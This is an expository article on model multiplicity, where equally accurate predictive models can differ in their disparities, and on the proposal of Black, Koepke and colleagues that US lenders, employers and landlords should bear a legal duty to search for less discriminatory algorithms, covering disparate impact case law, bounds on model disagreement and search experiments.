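# Model multiplicity and the legal duty to search for less discriminatory algorithms

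## Equally accurate models and the law of unequal effects

Model multiplicity occurs when several models perform equally well on the same prediction task but differ in their workings or their predictions. American lenders, employers and landlords use predictive models to estimate who will repay a loan, do a job well or keep up with the rent, and these tasks rarely have a single best model. Two models with the same error rate can approve different people, and can also approve different proportions of men and women, or of Black and white applicants.

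Since 1971, US civil rights law has treated some neutral practices as unlawful because of their unequal effects on a group, without requiring proof of intent. This doctrine is called disparate impact. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) connect it to model multiplicity. They argue that firms using predictive models in employment, housing and credit should have a duty to make and document a reasonable search, before using a model, for an equally good one with less unequal effects, and to adopt a suitable one if they find it.

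### How equally good models come to differ

Equally accurate models can differ in two ways, which Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call procedural and predictive multiplicity. Procedural multiplicity is a difference in the models' internals, such as which facts about an applicant they use and how they combine them. For example, two credit-scoring models gave identical predictions for every person in the data, but the explanation for one relied on gender and the explanation for the other on income and tax payments. Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models give different predictions for the same people. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) had earlier called the idea the "Rashomon effect", after the film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same crime. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*,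 named predictive multiplicity and introduced formal measures of it.

The differences come from choices developers make after the firm has settled what to predict. They pick the input features, the records that go into the training sample, the class of model (a linear formula, a forest of decision trees, a neural network) and the random seed, the number that sets the starting point of training. A different choice often produces a model about as good. Breiman considered choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are about 140,000 combinations, and generally many of them fit within 1% of the best but lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. When he removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained one small neural network 100 times from different random starting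 weights and found 32 distinct solutions, all with about equal error.

Developers make some of these choices with a purpose and some by convention. Others are arbitrary in the sense used in *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers. The choice of random seed is arbitrary in this sense because nobody can tell how a seed will affect the finished model until training is over. This matters legally because a firm can hardly defend its seed as a considered business decision.

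Models with nearly the same accuracy can disagree about many people. Marx and colleagues studied records of criminal defendants that the news organisation ProPublica had assembled to examine COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. They found that one linear model was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave the opposite prediction for over 17% of the people. For 44% of the people, the prediction depended on which model within that 1% was chosen.

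### Two lenders' models, 200 applicants

Whether this disagreement matters to a group depends on which people the models misclassify. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and 50 of each would repay it. A lender can choose between two models.

| | Would repay, approved | Would repay, refused | Would default, approved | Would default, refused | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
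| Model A, men | 45 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 60 |
| Model A, women | 35 | 15 | 5 | 45 | 40 |
| Model B, men | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B, women | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Each model makes 40 mistakes in 200 decisions, so it is 80% accurate overall, and it is also 80% accurate for men and for women separately. But Model A's mistakes favour men. It approves 15 men who will default and refuses 5 who would repay, while it approves 5 women who will default and refuses 15 who would repay. Model B makes 10 mistakes of each kind for each sex.

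The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision, and the disparity is the difference between two groups' selection rates. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) writes the disparity of a model h as E[h(X) | g = 0] − E[h(X) | g = 1]. In this notation, h(X) is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, g = 0 marks the reference group (here men), and g = 1 marks the protected group (women). The disparity is 60 − 40 = 20 percentage points under Model A and zero under Model B.

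On these figures, the lender would lose nothing by switching models, because under either one it makes 100 loans, of which 80 are repaid and 20 are not.

### How far equally accurate models can disagree

In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Black and colleagues worked out how much multiplicity to expect. Take a set of models that all have the same error rate L. Draw two of them at random, and an applicant at random, and let I be the probability that the two models give that applicant different answers. Then

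I ≤ 2L.

When there are only two possible answers, two models can differ on an applicant only where one of them is wrong. If each is wrong on a share L of applicants, they can disagree about at most 2L. The lender's models have L = 0.2, so any two of them can disagree about at most 40% of applicants, or 80 people. Models A and B must disagree about at least 20, since ten men lose a loan in the switch and ten women gain one. Marx and colleagues had earlier proved a similar bound for a baseline model and a competitor whose error is higher by at most ε. Those two models can disagree about a share of at most twice the baseline's error plus ε.

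A low error rate therefore leaves little room for disagreement, which seems to favour the common intuition that good models converge on one right answer. A second theorem makes that intuition exact. Let R be the error rate of the best possible predictor, the one that always picks the likelier outcome given the inputs. R is above zero wherever chance plays a part. If every applicant's probability of repaying differs from one half by more than some fixed margin c, then

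I ≤ (L − R)/c.

As L approaches R, disagreement shrinks to zero. For example, with R = 0.15 and c = 0.2, models with 20% error can disagree about at most 25% of applicants, and models with 16% error about at most 5%. The condition on c is needed because an applicant who is equally likely to succeed or fail has no right answer, so even perfect predictors could differ. Black and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it helps much in practice, because real models are far enough from the best possible predictor to leave plenty of room for disagreement.

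They then tie multiplicity to variance, the tendency of a training method to produce a different model on each run. For each applicant, take the answer that most models in the set give, and let V be the average probability that a randomly drawn model departs from it. Then

½V ≤ I ≤ 2V.

To see why, suppose a minority share p of the models dissents from the majority on some applicant. Two random draws disagree about that applicant with probability 2p(1 − p), and since p is at most one half, this lies between p and 2p. (That arithmetic gives a better floor than the published one, V instead of half of V.)

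Greater accuracy can bring more multiplicity. A simple model, such as a straight line between approvals and refusals, tends to be stable but systematically wrong. A more complex model can fit the data more closely and make fewer errors overall, but its boundary shifts whenever the random seed or training sample changes. Suppose outcomes are fully predictable in principle. A simple method that always returns the same rule, wrong about the same 25% of applicants, shows no multiplicity. A complex method that is wrong about an independently random 8% on each run is much more accurate, but two of its runs disagree about nearly 15% of applicants (2 × 0.08 × 0.92). More training data should instead reduce multiplicity, because it reduces variance.

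None of these results guarantees that a model with less disparity exists. The upper bounds limit how much the models can disagree, but they allow for no disagreement at all. The lower bound counts changed decisions regardless of whose they are. For example, the lender could also have a Model C that makes as many errors of each type in each group as Model A, but about entirely different people. A and C would disagree about 80 applicants, the most the theorem allows, yet both would approve 60 men and 40 women.

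Black and colleagues argue in their 2024 article that a less discriminatory model "almost always" exists wherever a model has a disparate impact. This claim relies on probability as well as the theorems. Experiments keep finding large sets of equally accurate models, and a developer who was not looking for the one with the smallest disparity is very unlikely to have picked it by luck. The argument is plausible, but it leaves open how large the improvement would be. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) shows that the sizes of the groups and their rates of repayment also limit which combinations of accuracy and disparity any model can reach.

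### Disparate impact in three steps

The legal half of the argument starts with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which Black workers challenged education and test requirements that disproportionately excluded them from their employer's more desirable jobs. The Supreme Court held that such requirements violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 unless business necessity justifies them, because the statute is directed at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". Four years later, in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Court added that workers could still defeat a justified test by showing that another test would serve the employer as well without a similar racial effect. Congress wrote these rules into Title VII in 1991.

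A case now runs in three steps, and Laufer and colleagues illustrate them with a loan. A woman whom the lender has refused shows that its model approves men at a higher rate than women. The lender answers with business necessity, the justification that a defendant must give for a practice with a disparate impact; it might show that the model predicts default reasonably well. She can then defeat that answer with a less discriminatory alternative, the legal term for any other practice that serves the lender's legitimate purpose with less disparate impact. If the lender uses Model A, then Model B is what she needs. (Courts and agencies have disagreed about whether the defendant must also prove, as part of its justification, that no such alternative was available.)

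Three federal statutes matter here, and the justification differs among them. Black and colleagues give the wording as it stood in 2024:

| Field | Statute | What the defendant must show about the practice |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | It is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity" |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act | It is "necessary to achieve one or more substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests" |
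| Credit | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) | It "meets a legitimate business need" |

To meet the Title VII standard, an employer typically has to validate a hiring test with statistical evidence that it measures abilities relevant to the job. The disparate impact doctrine is most secure in employment, where it is in the statute itself. The Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, in *Inclusive Communities*, that the doctrine applies to housing. The Court has never squarely decided whether it applies to credit, and lower courts relied on Regulation B, the rule that implements ECOA. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from that regulation in 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, as part of a wider federal retreat.

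All three statutes also forbid disparate treatment, which is discriminating intentionally or using a protected characteristic in the decision. ECOA, for example, bars lenders from considering race or sex, so lenders keep both out of their models' inputs. That may not help the women in the example, because other inputs can carry much of the same information. Procedural multiplicity means that a developer can remove a forbidden feature and still end up with the same predictions. A plaintiff alleging disparate treatment would struggle to challenge a model that nobody designed to discriminate and that never uses an applicant's sex. The focus is therefore on disparate impact, where the difference between the 60 and the 40 is itself the evidence.

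### What counts as a less discriminatory algorithm

A less discriminatory algorithm, or LDA, is a model that performs as well as the baseline model, within a stated margin, and has a meaningfully smaller disparity. The baseline model is the one that the firm uses or intends to use. Write P for performance and D for disparity, and call the baseline h₀. A model h is then an LDA if

|P(h) − P(h₀)| ≤ ε, and D(h) is meaningfully smaller than D(h₀).

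The performance margin ε (epsilon) is the largest difference in performance at which two models still count as equally good. Black and colleagues deliberately define a less discriminatory algorithm more narrowly than the legal term "less discriminatory alternative", which need not involve an algorithm at all. They think the law should sometimes also require a firm to adopt a fairer model whose performance falls outside this margin, but they exclude such models from their definition to isolate what multiplicity alone can achieve.

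The size of ε matters because a wider margin admits more candidate models. The 2022 paper by Black and colleagues describes differences that are "functionally indistinguishable", such as 97.8989% against 97.8990%. In the 2024 article, the margin depends on the setting, and two models are equivalent if the organisation could swap one for the other without noticing any difference in its operations. Marx and colleagues tolerate a gap because a model that comes second on the training data may well perform best on new applicants. They would make ε wide enough that the set probably includes whichever model will do best in use.

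On small samples, small differences between models may be due to chance. An accuracy of 80% measured on 200 applicants has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so a lender with only that evidence has little reason to call an 80% model more accurate than a 79% one. Likewise, a 20-point disparity measured on 100 men and 100 women has a standard error of about 7 points, so an alternative that appears to reduce it by two or three points may not have reduced it at all.

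Accuracy is also only one measure of performance. Lenders that predict a probability of default often measure how well a model ranks applicants by risk. Ganesh and colleagues define equivalence over several measures, each with its own threshold. A lender worried about bad loans could require that an alternative approve no more future defaulters than the baseline does. Model B would meet that requirement, because it and the baseline each approve 20 future defaulters.

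## The case for a duty to search

A lender that compares models only on accuracy has no reason to prefer either Model A or Model B, so it will use whichever one its developers happen to produce. Black and colleagues (2022) argue that such a lender cannot properly justify its decisions to the people it refuses. The usual justification is that the lender used the most accurate model available, but this assumes that only one model is the most accurate. If Model A refuses a woman whom Model B would approve, the lender cannot cite accuracy to explain why it chose A.

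A study of 500,000 credit files compared the scores that the three credit bureaus gave the same person, and for 29% of people those scores were 50 or more points apart. If the bureaus hold similar information and predict default about equally well, much of this divergence is probably due to predictive multiplicity.

Their remedy is a "meta-rule", a written set of criteria beyond accuracy, each with a reason, that a model must meet before the firm will consider using it. Their example for a lender requires a model to be over 95% accurate, to use only the applicant's recent banking activity, and to approve nearly equal shares of the creditworthy people in each group. Model A would fail the last test because it approves 90% of the men who would repay but only 70% of the women who would. Model B would pass it because it approves 80% of each.

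The firm's criteria for choosing a model should name the outcome it wants, such as a smaller disparity, since dropping a suspect feature may leave the disparity unchanged. The firm should also record its limits on money, staff and data, so that an auditor or a refused applicant can judge how thoroughly it searched. If several models still qualify, the firm can take their majority vote, pick one at random for each decision, or pick one at random and use it for everybody. Black and colleagues think majority voting suits a government agency that must be consistent, while picking a model at random each time suits trivial, repeated decisions such as which advertisement to show.

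The 2022 paper also contains an early form of the legal argument. The official commentary on ECOA, as it then stood, made less discriminatory alternatives relevant to lenders, and these include equally accurate models with smaller disparities. A lender that ignored such a model therefore ran a legal risk, even if its own model was accurate and used no forbidden feature. Black and colleagues described this as the risk of failing to adopt the *least* discriminatory of the equally accurate models, which is a demanding standard. Two years later, Black and Barocas argued for a less demanding one in their article with the discrimination-law scholar Pauline Kim and Logan Koepke and Mingwei Hsu of the nonprofit Upturn.

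### From multiplicity to a duty

The 2024 article claims that a less discriminatory model that performs equally well almost always exists, but ordinary development is unlikely to find one. Black and colleagues describe development as a tree in which each choice follows one branch and leaves the others unexplored. A developer who settles early on one set of input features never sees the models that other sets would have produced. If the developer then keeps the most accurate candidate, nothing in the process draws attention to its disparity.

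Someone has to search deliberately for less discriminatory models, and the developer can do so far more easily than a plaintiff. Developers already train many candidate models and compare their accuracy, so they can compare disparities at the same time. A refused applicant may not know that a model disadvantages her group, because she has no data on the other applicants. To look for an alternative, she would need the model, the training data, and a record of the choices its developers made. Firms resist disclosing these things, and may never have written down the reasons for their choices. She would also have to pay for expert help and computing time. An independent monitor took almost two years to find alternatives to a model used by the online lender Upstart, even with the company's cooperation, and by then Upstart had moved to a newer model.

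Paul Ohm, reviewing the article for Jotwell in 2024, agreed that these burdens might be insurmountable for plaintiffs. If so, multiplicity would change little in practice as long as plaintiffs had to find the alternative themselves. (Ohm is not an entirely detached witness, since the authors thank him for comments on their draft.)

Under all three statutes, the defendant's justification refers to need or necessity. Black and colleagues take this to imply that the firm could not have reached its goal another way. If a reasonable search would have turned up Model B, the lender did not need Model A. They conclude that, to justify its model at step two, a defendant should have to show that it made a reasonable search before using the model and could not find a suitable LDA. A shorter version of the article, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues,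 2024), says that courts should ask what reasonable steps the defendant took instead of whether the plaintiff can offer an alternative.

The statutory wording supports this argument better in housing than in lending. A landlord's practice must be "necessary to achieve" a legitimate interest, whereas a lender's practice had only to meet "a legitimate business need". Model A meets the need to predict default, even though Model B would meet it too.

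There is also a gap between the argument from necessity and the duty to search, because Model A's necessity depends on whether an equally good alternative existed, while the duty concerns how the lender behaved. A lender that never searched would fail at step two even if no equally good model was fairer, and a lender that searched diligently but missed Model B would pass. Multiplicity narrows this gap because, if a fairer and equally good model almost always exists, a lender that did not search has almost certainly missed one. But the missed improvement may be tiny, so the argument needs evidence that ordinary searches find worthwhile improvements.

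### How a case would run

Suppose the woman whom Model A refused sues and proves its disparity. The lender must then show that the model serves a legitimate need, defend the way it measures performance, and produce evidence of its search, such as records of how different combinations of input features changed the disparity. She can reply that the search was inadequate, for instance because the lender never compared the disparities of candidate models it had already trained. If the developers had found Model B and rejected it, the lender would have to show that business necessity still required Model A.

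Step three would not change. If the court finds the search reasonable, the woman can still produce Model B herself, and the lender would then have to adopt it. But Black and colleagues would not hold a lender liable for past discrimination if the lender's search had followed best practice. Firms would therefore have a reason to search and keep good records. At present, a firm that never measures its models' disparities creates no evidence for a plaintiff to use. Under the duty, a firm with no evidence of a search would lose at step two.

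Black and colleagues also want legislators and regulators to write the duty into new rules on algorithms. Many proposed rules would require firms to audit their models or assess their impact, but leave open what a firm must do when it finds a disparity. The duty would require the firm to look for a less discriminatory model and to use it if it is suitable.

### How great a change in the law?

Black and colleagues say that their proposal would not radically change the law, though they acknowledge that no court had yet considered it. American authorities have disagreed since 1971 about who must deal with alternatives. The main ones, as the 2024 article reports them, are these (a "circuit" is a federal appeals court with its own region):

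| Year | Authority | Field | Who must deal with alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | *Robinson v. Lorillard*, Fourth Circuit | Employment | Defendant: must show that no acceptable one exists |
| 1975 | *Albemarle*, Supreme Court | Employment | Plaintiff: may show one after the employer justifies its test |
| 1977 | *Resident Advisory Board v. Rizzo*, Third Circuit | Housing | Defendant first, then plaintiff |
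| 1978 | Uniform Guidelines, four federal agencies | Employment | Employer: must make a reasonable effort to find them |
| 1991 | Civil Rights Act | Employment | Plaintiff |
| 1993 | *Bradley v. Pizzaco*, Eighth Circuit | Employment | Defendant: must show that no effective one exists |
| 2006 | *EEOC v. Dial*, Eighth Circuit | Employment | Defendant: must show that other measures could not do as well |
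| 2011 | *Mt. Holly*, Third Circuit | Housing | Defendant first, then plaintiff |
| 2013 | Rule of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) | Housing | Plaintiff |

In employment law, a line of precedent supports Black and colleagues' argument for a duty to search. Three more circuits had adopted the *Lorillard* rule by 1974. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court then described the plaintiff's opportunity to show an alternative, but only in passing, because it had already found the employer's tests unlawful on other grounds. It cited *Lorillard* elsewhere in the opinion without criticising it. Black and colleagues infer that *Albemarle* gave plaintiffs an additional way to win without relieving defendants of their earlier burden.

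That reading became harder to defend in 1991, when Congress expressly gave plaintiffs the burden of showing an alternative. They must make this showing under the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Supreme Court made such cases harder to win in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio*. Congress did not explain what that law was, so the authors can argue that *Lorillard* was still part of it. But if defendants already had to rule out every alternative at step two, plaintiffs would have little left to prove at step three.

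Both of the later employment decisions that support the authors' argument come from one circuit. In *Bradley*, a company forbade its delivery drivers to wear beards. The rule disproportionately excluded Black men, who more often have a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The court held that the company had not shown business necessity, since it could easily have made a medical exception. In *Dial*, the court rejected the employer's argument that the plaintiff must bear the burden on alternatives. Both are useful precedents for linking alternatives to necessity, but *Bradley* depended on a single obvious alternative, and a court could follow it without requiring an employer to explore hundreds of candidate models.

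The Uniform Guidelines are closer to the proposal because they cover the employer's effort to find alternatives. Under them, an employer that validates a hiring test should also investigate suitable alternatives with as little adverse impact as possible, and document what it investigated. Their future is doubtful, however. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to rescind its interpretive portions of the guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

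The authors also relied on guidance that the EEOC issued in 2023, under which an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory algorithm that it had considered during development. The National Law Review reports that this guidance is no longer on the agency's website. The guidance supported only part of the duty anyway, because it did not cover models that the employer never looked for.

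In housing cases, the Third Circuit's decisions show that both parties can bear a burden of proof about alternatives. In *Rizzo*, the defendant had to show that no less discriminatory alternative would serve its interest, and only then did the burden return to the plaintiff. The Second Circuit placed a similar burden on defendants, while the Sixth, Eighth and Tenth Circuits placed it on plaintiffs, as HUD did in 2013. Black and colleagues accept that HUD would probably have to amend its rule to create a duty to search.

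There is little legal authority for such a duty in credit. In December 1994 the Federal Reserve Board proposed a comment that would have required a lender whose credit-scoring system had a disparate impact to show that no less discriminatory alternative was available. The Board dropped it six months later, after public commenters objected to the standard of proof. The later official commentary suggested that the burden was on the plaintiff.

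The claim of continuity is therefore strongest in employment, where courts could adopt the duty by reviving a minority view, and weakest in housing, where it conflicts with an explicit rule. Ohm, who admires the article, notes in Jotwell that its authors concede that courts have not broadly adopted their reading of step two. In one respect, though, the proposed duty is less demanding than the Fourth Circuit's 1971 rule in *Lorillard*, because an employer would have to show only that it had searched properly for an acceptable alternative, not that none existed.

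### Proving a negative

This difference is the core of their answer to a long-standing objection. HUD explained in 2013 that it made the most sense to give plaintiffs the burden of proving a less discriminatory alternative, because neither party would then have to prove a negative. A lender can show which models it trained, how it compared them and why it stopped searching, even though it cannot show that no fairer model exists among all those it might have built.

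Black and colleagues add that algorithmic alternatives are unusually easy to compare. A lender can run two credit models on the same past applicants and measure the accuracy and disparity of each, whereas a court may struggle to decide whether a housing development on another site would serve a city's purposes as well. Black and colleagues therefore limit their proposal to algorithms, though they leave open whether firms should also have to look for other kinds of alternatives. In their view, the important question is how much a firm should spend on looking.

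The reply works against the objection as HUD put it. It leaves courts with the difficult task of deciding how much searching is enough.

### What a firm would have to do

A firm would need four processes, and would breach the duty if it lacked any of them or could not explain how it carried them out. It must collect or infer the demographic data needed to measure disparities, and protect those data from other uses. It must test the model for disparate impact before deployment and keep testing it afterwards. It must search for less discriminatory algorithms (LDAs) and document why it stopped where it did. It must also have a way to decide when to adopt an LDA and to put it into use.

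The need for data is a problem for lenders because, as of 2024, Regulation B generally barred them from asking applicants about race or sex. Mortgage lenders had to collect some of this information under a different rule, but other lenders would have to infer it, or the law would have to change. The authors also expect the firm to search again whenever it retrains the model, sees its disparity change, or has reason to think that better search methods have become available.

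Some of the interventions they suggest are simple. Developers routinely train a model under many different settings and let software pick the most accurate version. They could also measure each version's disparity and use it to choose among versions that are about equally accurate. Developers can also train the model on different subsets of the features they already have. They should then check the chosen model's disparity on data kept out of development, because the smallest disparity among many candidates may be due to chance.

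A firm can also change what it predicts. A lender might compare models that define default as 12, 16 or 20 weeks without payment. In research on models for selecting US tax audits, predicting how much income people had failed to report, rather than just whether they had complied, shifted audits away from lower-income and Black taxpayers. But changing the prediction target goes beyond multiplicity as Black and colleagues defined it in 2022, which took the target as fixed. It also weakens the claim that algorithms are easy to compare. A model that is 85% accurate about one definition of default is not obviously better or worse than a model that is 83% accurate about another.

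### How much searching is reasonable

Black and colleagues say a firm need not find the least discriminatory model, which would often be impossible and could consume enormous resources. The firm's duty depends on the costs, best practice and the severity of the disparity.

A firm could not use the money it had already spent on a model as a reason to keep it, if it would never have deployed that model had it considered disparate impact from the start. It should also make any improvement that pays for itself. For example, collecting more information about applicants may reduce the disparity and improve accuracy enough to cover the expense. Beyond that, the firm should follow methods that independent research has found effective and that experience suggests firms can carry out. This standard would rise as methods improve and become cheaper, and no firm could undercut its competitors by refusing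 to search. The standard should draw on research because one based only on industry custom would require very little of firms in an industry where none of them search.

A firm should spend more where the disparity is larger. The authors find some precedent for this in a 1971 decision, where the EEOC stated that the expense an employer must reasonably bear rises in proportion to the impact. The court in *Lorillard* also held that an employer could not justify an otherwise unlawful practice by the expense of changing it. But other courts have rejected costly alternatives, particularly when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity.

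The firm would also have to justify its measure of performance and its performance margin ε. Otherwise it could search at length but set ε so narrow that no alternative ever qualified. A good search also would not excuse a model that the firm should not use at all. Tenant-screening models, for example, rely on eviction and criminal records that Black and colleagues consider tainted by discrimination. They want landlords to stop using such models, and see little point in searching for a slightly fairer version.

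Even with these guides, a firm may find it hard to know when to stop searching. In one case, FairPlay, a company that tests models for lenders, found no suitable LDAs after 100 searches but found some after 300.

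## Whether a search finds a fairer model that works as well

FairPlay's extra searches may have found better models, or some models may have looked fairer on the test data by luck because there were so many to choose from.

A search helps future applicants only if a fairer and equally accurate model exists on the firm's past data, the developers can find it, and it remains so for new applicants. Black and colleagues infer, but do not prove, that such a model "almost always" exists, and their claim addresses only the first condition.

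### What past data allow

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and this time 60 of the men and 40 of the women would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so it has a disparity of 20 percentage points. The lender can reduce the disparity only by making mistakes. It can refuse men who would repay or approve women who would default, and each such mistake narrows the gap by one point. With 10 mistakes in 200 decisions (5% error), the disparity can fall to 10 points at best. With 20 mistakes (10% error), it can reach zero. For two groups of equal size, with repayment rates r₁ and r₂ and an error rate of e, the disparity D obeys

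D ≥ |r₁ − r₂| − 2e.

Laufer and colleagues prove a more general result, which covers groups of different sizes and lenders that mind one kind of mistake more than the other. They define the lender's utility as U = TPR − λFPR. TPR is the share of good borrowers that the model approves, FPR is the share of future defaulters that it approves, and λ is the weight the lender puts on approving defaulters. Let group 1 have the higher repayment rate. If the lender may decide some cases at random, a model with zero disparity and at least the baseline's utility exists exactly when the baseline's utility is no higher than

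U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (r₁ − r₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers who would repay and default. In the example, with λ = 1, the threshold is 0.8, which is the utility of a model that wrongly refuses 20 men. (The paper also prints a formula for the smallest disparity above the threshold, but it gives 80 points or more here. It seems to solve for utility instead of disparity.)

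The limit is looser when the disadvantaged group is small. If the repayment rates stay the same but 160 men and 40 women apply, the lender can close the gap by approving eight women who would default, an error rate of only 4%.

Laufer and colleagues conclude that a firm can rarely blame its disparity on this trade-off, because the limit matters only at levels of accuracy that real models seldom reach. That is a good answer to a lender who says that no alternative could exist, but it does not give the lender a model to use. To build the zero-disparity model, the lender would have to know who will repay, which it cannot, and choose its mistakes by sex, which the law forbids.

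### A smaller gap with fewer loans

Refusing 20 men who would repay removes the disparity without helping a single woman. An earlier version of the same paper, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, gives an example in which the lender even profits from a change of this kind. In terms of 100 men and 100 women, the baseline model approves all the men and 30 of the women. Of those it approves, 80 men and 10 women have only an even chance of repaying. If a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, the lender gains by refusing all 90. It then approves 20 men and 20 women, and the disparity falls from 70 points to zero. But if a default harms borrowers only half as much as a repaid loan helps them, the 90 are worse off on average, and no woman has gained a loan. (The paper's appendix appears to give the two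 weights the wrong way round.)

The proposed remedy also requires that an alternative leave borrowers no worse off. The lender need not know exactly how much weight, λ, borrowers give to a default. Borrowers' utility is linear in λ, so an alternative that improves it at two values of λ improves it at every value in between. In some cases, however, no alternative will satisfy both the lender and its borrowers.

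The later version drops this discussion and focuses more on how to define an LDA. The alternative in the example would meet that version's definition, because refusing people who have an even chance of repaying doesn't change expected accuracy.

### How hard the fairest model is to find

Suppose a lender sorts applicants into types with identical features and knows each type's true chance of repaying. Approving a type raises or lowers the disparity by a known amount. The lender needs to approve a set of types whose effects on the disparity nearly cancel, without losing utility. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether any improvement on the baseline exists is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their proof shows that a fast method would also solve a well-known hard problem, which is to decide whether any numbers in a list of positive and negative whole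 numbers add up to zero.

The difficulty comes from demanding an exact answer. If the lender rounds each push to a small fraction of a point, it can tabulate the best utility available at each total and get very close to the smallest disparity in reasonable time. A plaintiff could then find only a trivial improvement. The paper states this guarantee as a ratio and omits the proof. A ratio fails when the smallest disparity is zero, because coming within 1% of zero means reaching zero exactly. A tolerance in percentage points avoids the problem. The paper also reports simulations of 250 small problems, of which 164 had a less discriminatory algorithm. The approximate methods found one in a high proportion of these, while the exact method's worst running times rose steeply as the inputs grew.

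For simple models, developers can also search exactly. Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun (2024) used mixed-integer programming, a technique for optimising over whole-number choices, to find less discriminatory linear models for lending. According to Laufer and colleagues, the method works on a fixed dataset and caps the rates of both false approvals and false refusals. Capping false refusals at the baseline's rate would rule out the alternative that refuses 90 more people, since about half of them would have repaid.

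Limited computing power is therefore a weak excuse for not searching. But a real lender has only a sample of past borrowers from which to estimate the chances of repayment.

### Fairer only by chance

Suppose the lender trains 100 models that all have a true disparity of 20 points, and tests each one on 100 men and 100 women, which gives a standard error of about 7 points. If the errors were independent, the fairest-looking model would on average show a disparity of less than 3 points, and the lender could report a large improvement that did not exist. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the same search would show a disparity of about 18 points. The effect is usually smaller because models tested on the same applicants share much of their error.

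Emily Black, Talia Gillis and Zara Yasmine Hall (2024) introduced the term "D-hacking" for this kind of problem. According to Laufer and colleagues, the three warn that fairness gains may not carry over to new people, and that requiring firms to report gains measured on their training data would invite manipulation.

Plaintiffs can also exploit chance, and they have more data to do it with. By the time of a lawsuit, a plaintiff may be able to see who applied after the lender deployed its model. She could propose a rule that approves everyone in the old data who repaid and everyone who has applied since. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no disparity on the new data, but it would be useless. That rule would fool nobody, but a flexible neural network can memorise its data in much the same way, and no clear line separates memorising from learning.

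Held-back data would reveal overfitting, but a court usually has none because the plaintiff has already seen all the data. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that the court can reasonably expect to be as accurate as the baseline, and significantly less discriminatory, when applied to new people. If the two models are of the same type, their measured results are a fair guide to how they will perform. If the lender uses a simple formula and the plaintiff offers a complex network, the court would have to judge case by case whether the network has merely fitted the existing data.

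Judging a lender by data on later applicants may also be unfair to it. Two models may look identical before deployment, and only later data may show that the one the lender rejected had the smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues would judge the lender's past conduct on the data it had at the time. A court choosing a model for future use would do better to use everything now known. Laufer and colleagues leave open how courts should reconcile fairness to the lender with choosing the best model for the future.

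Even with the later data, a lender cannot be sure which model is more accurate, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Amanda Coston, Ashesh Rambachan and Alexandra Chouldechova (2021) made an early attempt to study fairness across equally good models when these outcomes are missing.

### One hundred attempts

Laufer and colleagues also ran searches on two public datasets. The Adult dataset has 1994 census records for 32,561 Americans, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000. The other has 1,000 German credit records. For each method, they trained 10,000 variants of a model, either by resampling the training data or by changing the random seed. They then sampled up to 100 of these, picked the one with the smallest gap between men and women on one set of data, and tested it on another. They repeated the sampling 2,000 times. The table gives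 the results for 100 variants on the Adult data, relative to the average variant.

| Model | What varied | Change in disparity (points) | Change in utility | How often the pick was the fairest on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Training sample | −4.5 | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | Training sample | −1.7 | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest | Random seed | −0.6 | +0.013 | 30% |
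| Random forest | Training sample | −1.0 | +0.012 | 37% |

All four reductions in disparity persisted on the new data. For the random forest, the most accurate of the three models, utility rose slightly. But the random forest also had the largest initial disparity, and the search reduced it by at most one point. These searches require little effort and choose among chance variants of one model, so a deliberate effort could probably achieve more.

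On the German data, the searches did not significantly reduce the disparity. The models they chose were the fairest on new data between 0.4% and 1.8% of the time, about as often as a random choice among 100 models would be. The paper attributes this to the small sample and the tiny initial disparity.

Even on the Adult data, a search of the random forest usually did not select the variant that later proved fairest. Laufer and colleagues infer that it may be unwise to follow some scholars' proposal to punish firms for considering and rejecting a less discriminatory model. A firm that trains 100 models in good faith will often have rejected a less discriminatory one.

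### Many models, few different decisions

*Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies decisions in which the number of places is fixed. An employer with ten vacancies has to choose ten people, whereas a lender can approve everyone who meets its standard. If 50 of 100 applicants are qualified and there are 25 places, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to fill them with 21 qualified people and four unqualified ones, all equally good by the decision-maker's own standard. The question is how many of these a search through equally good models would reach.

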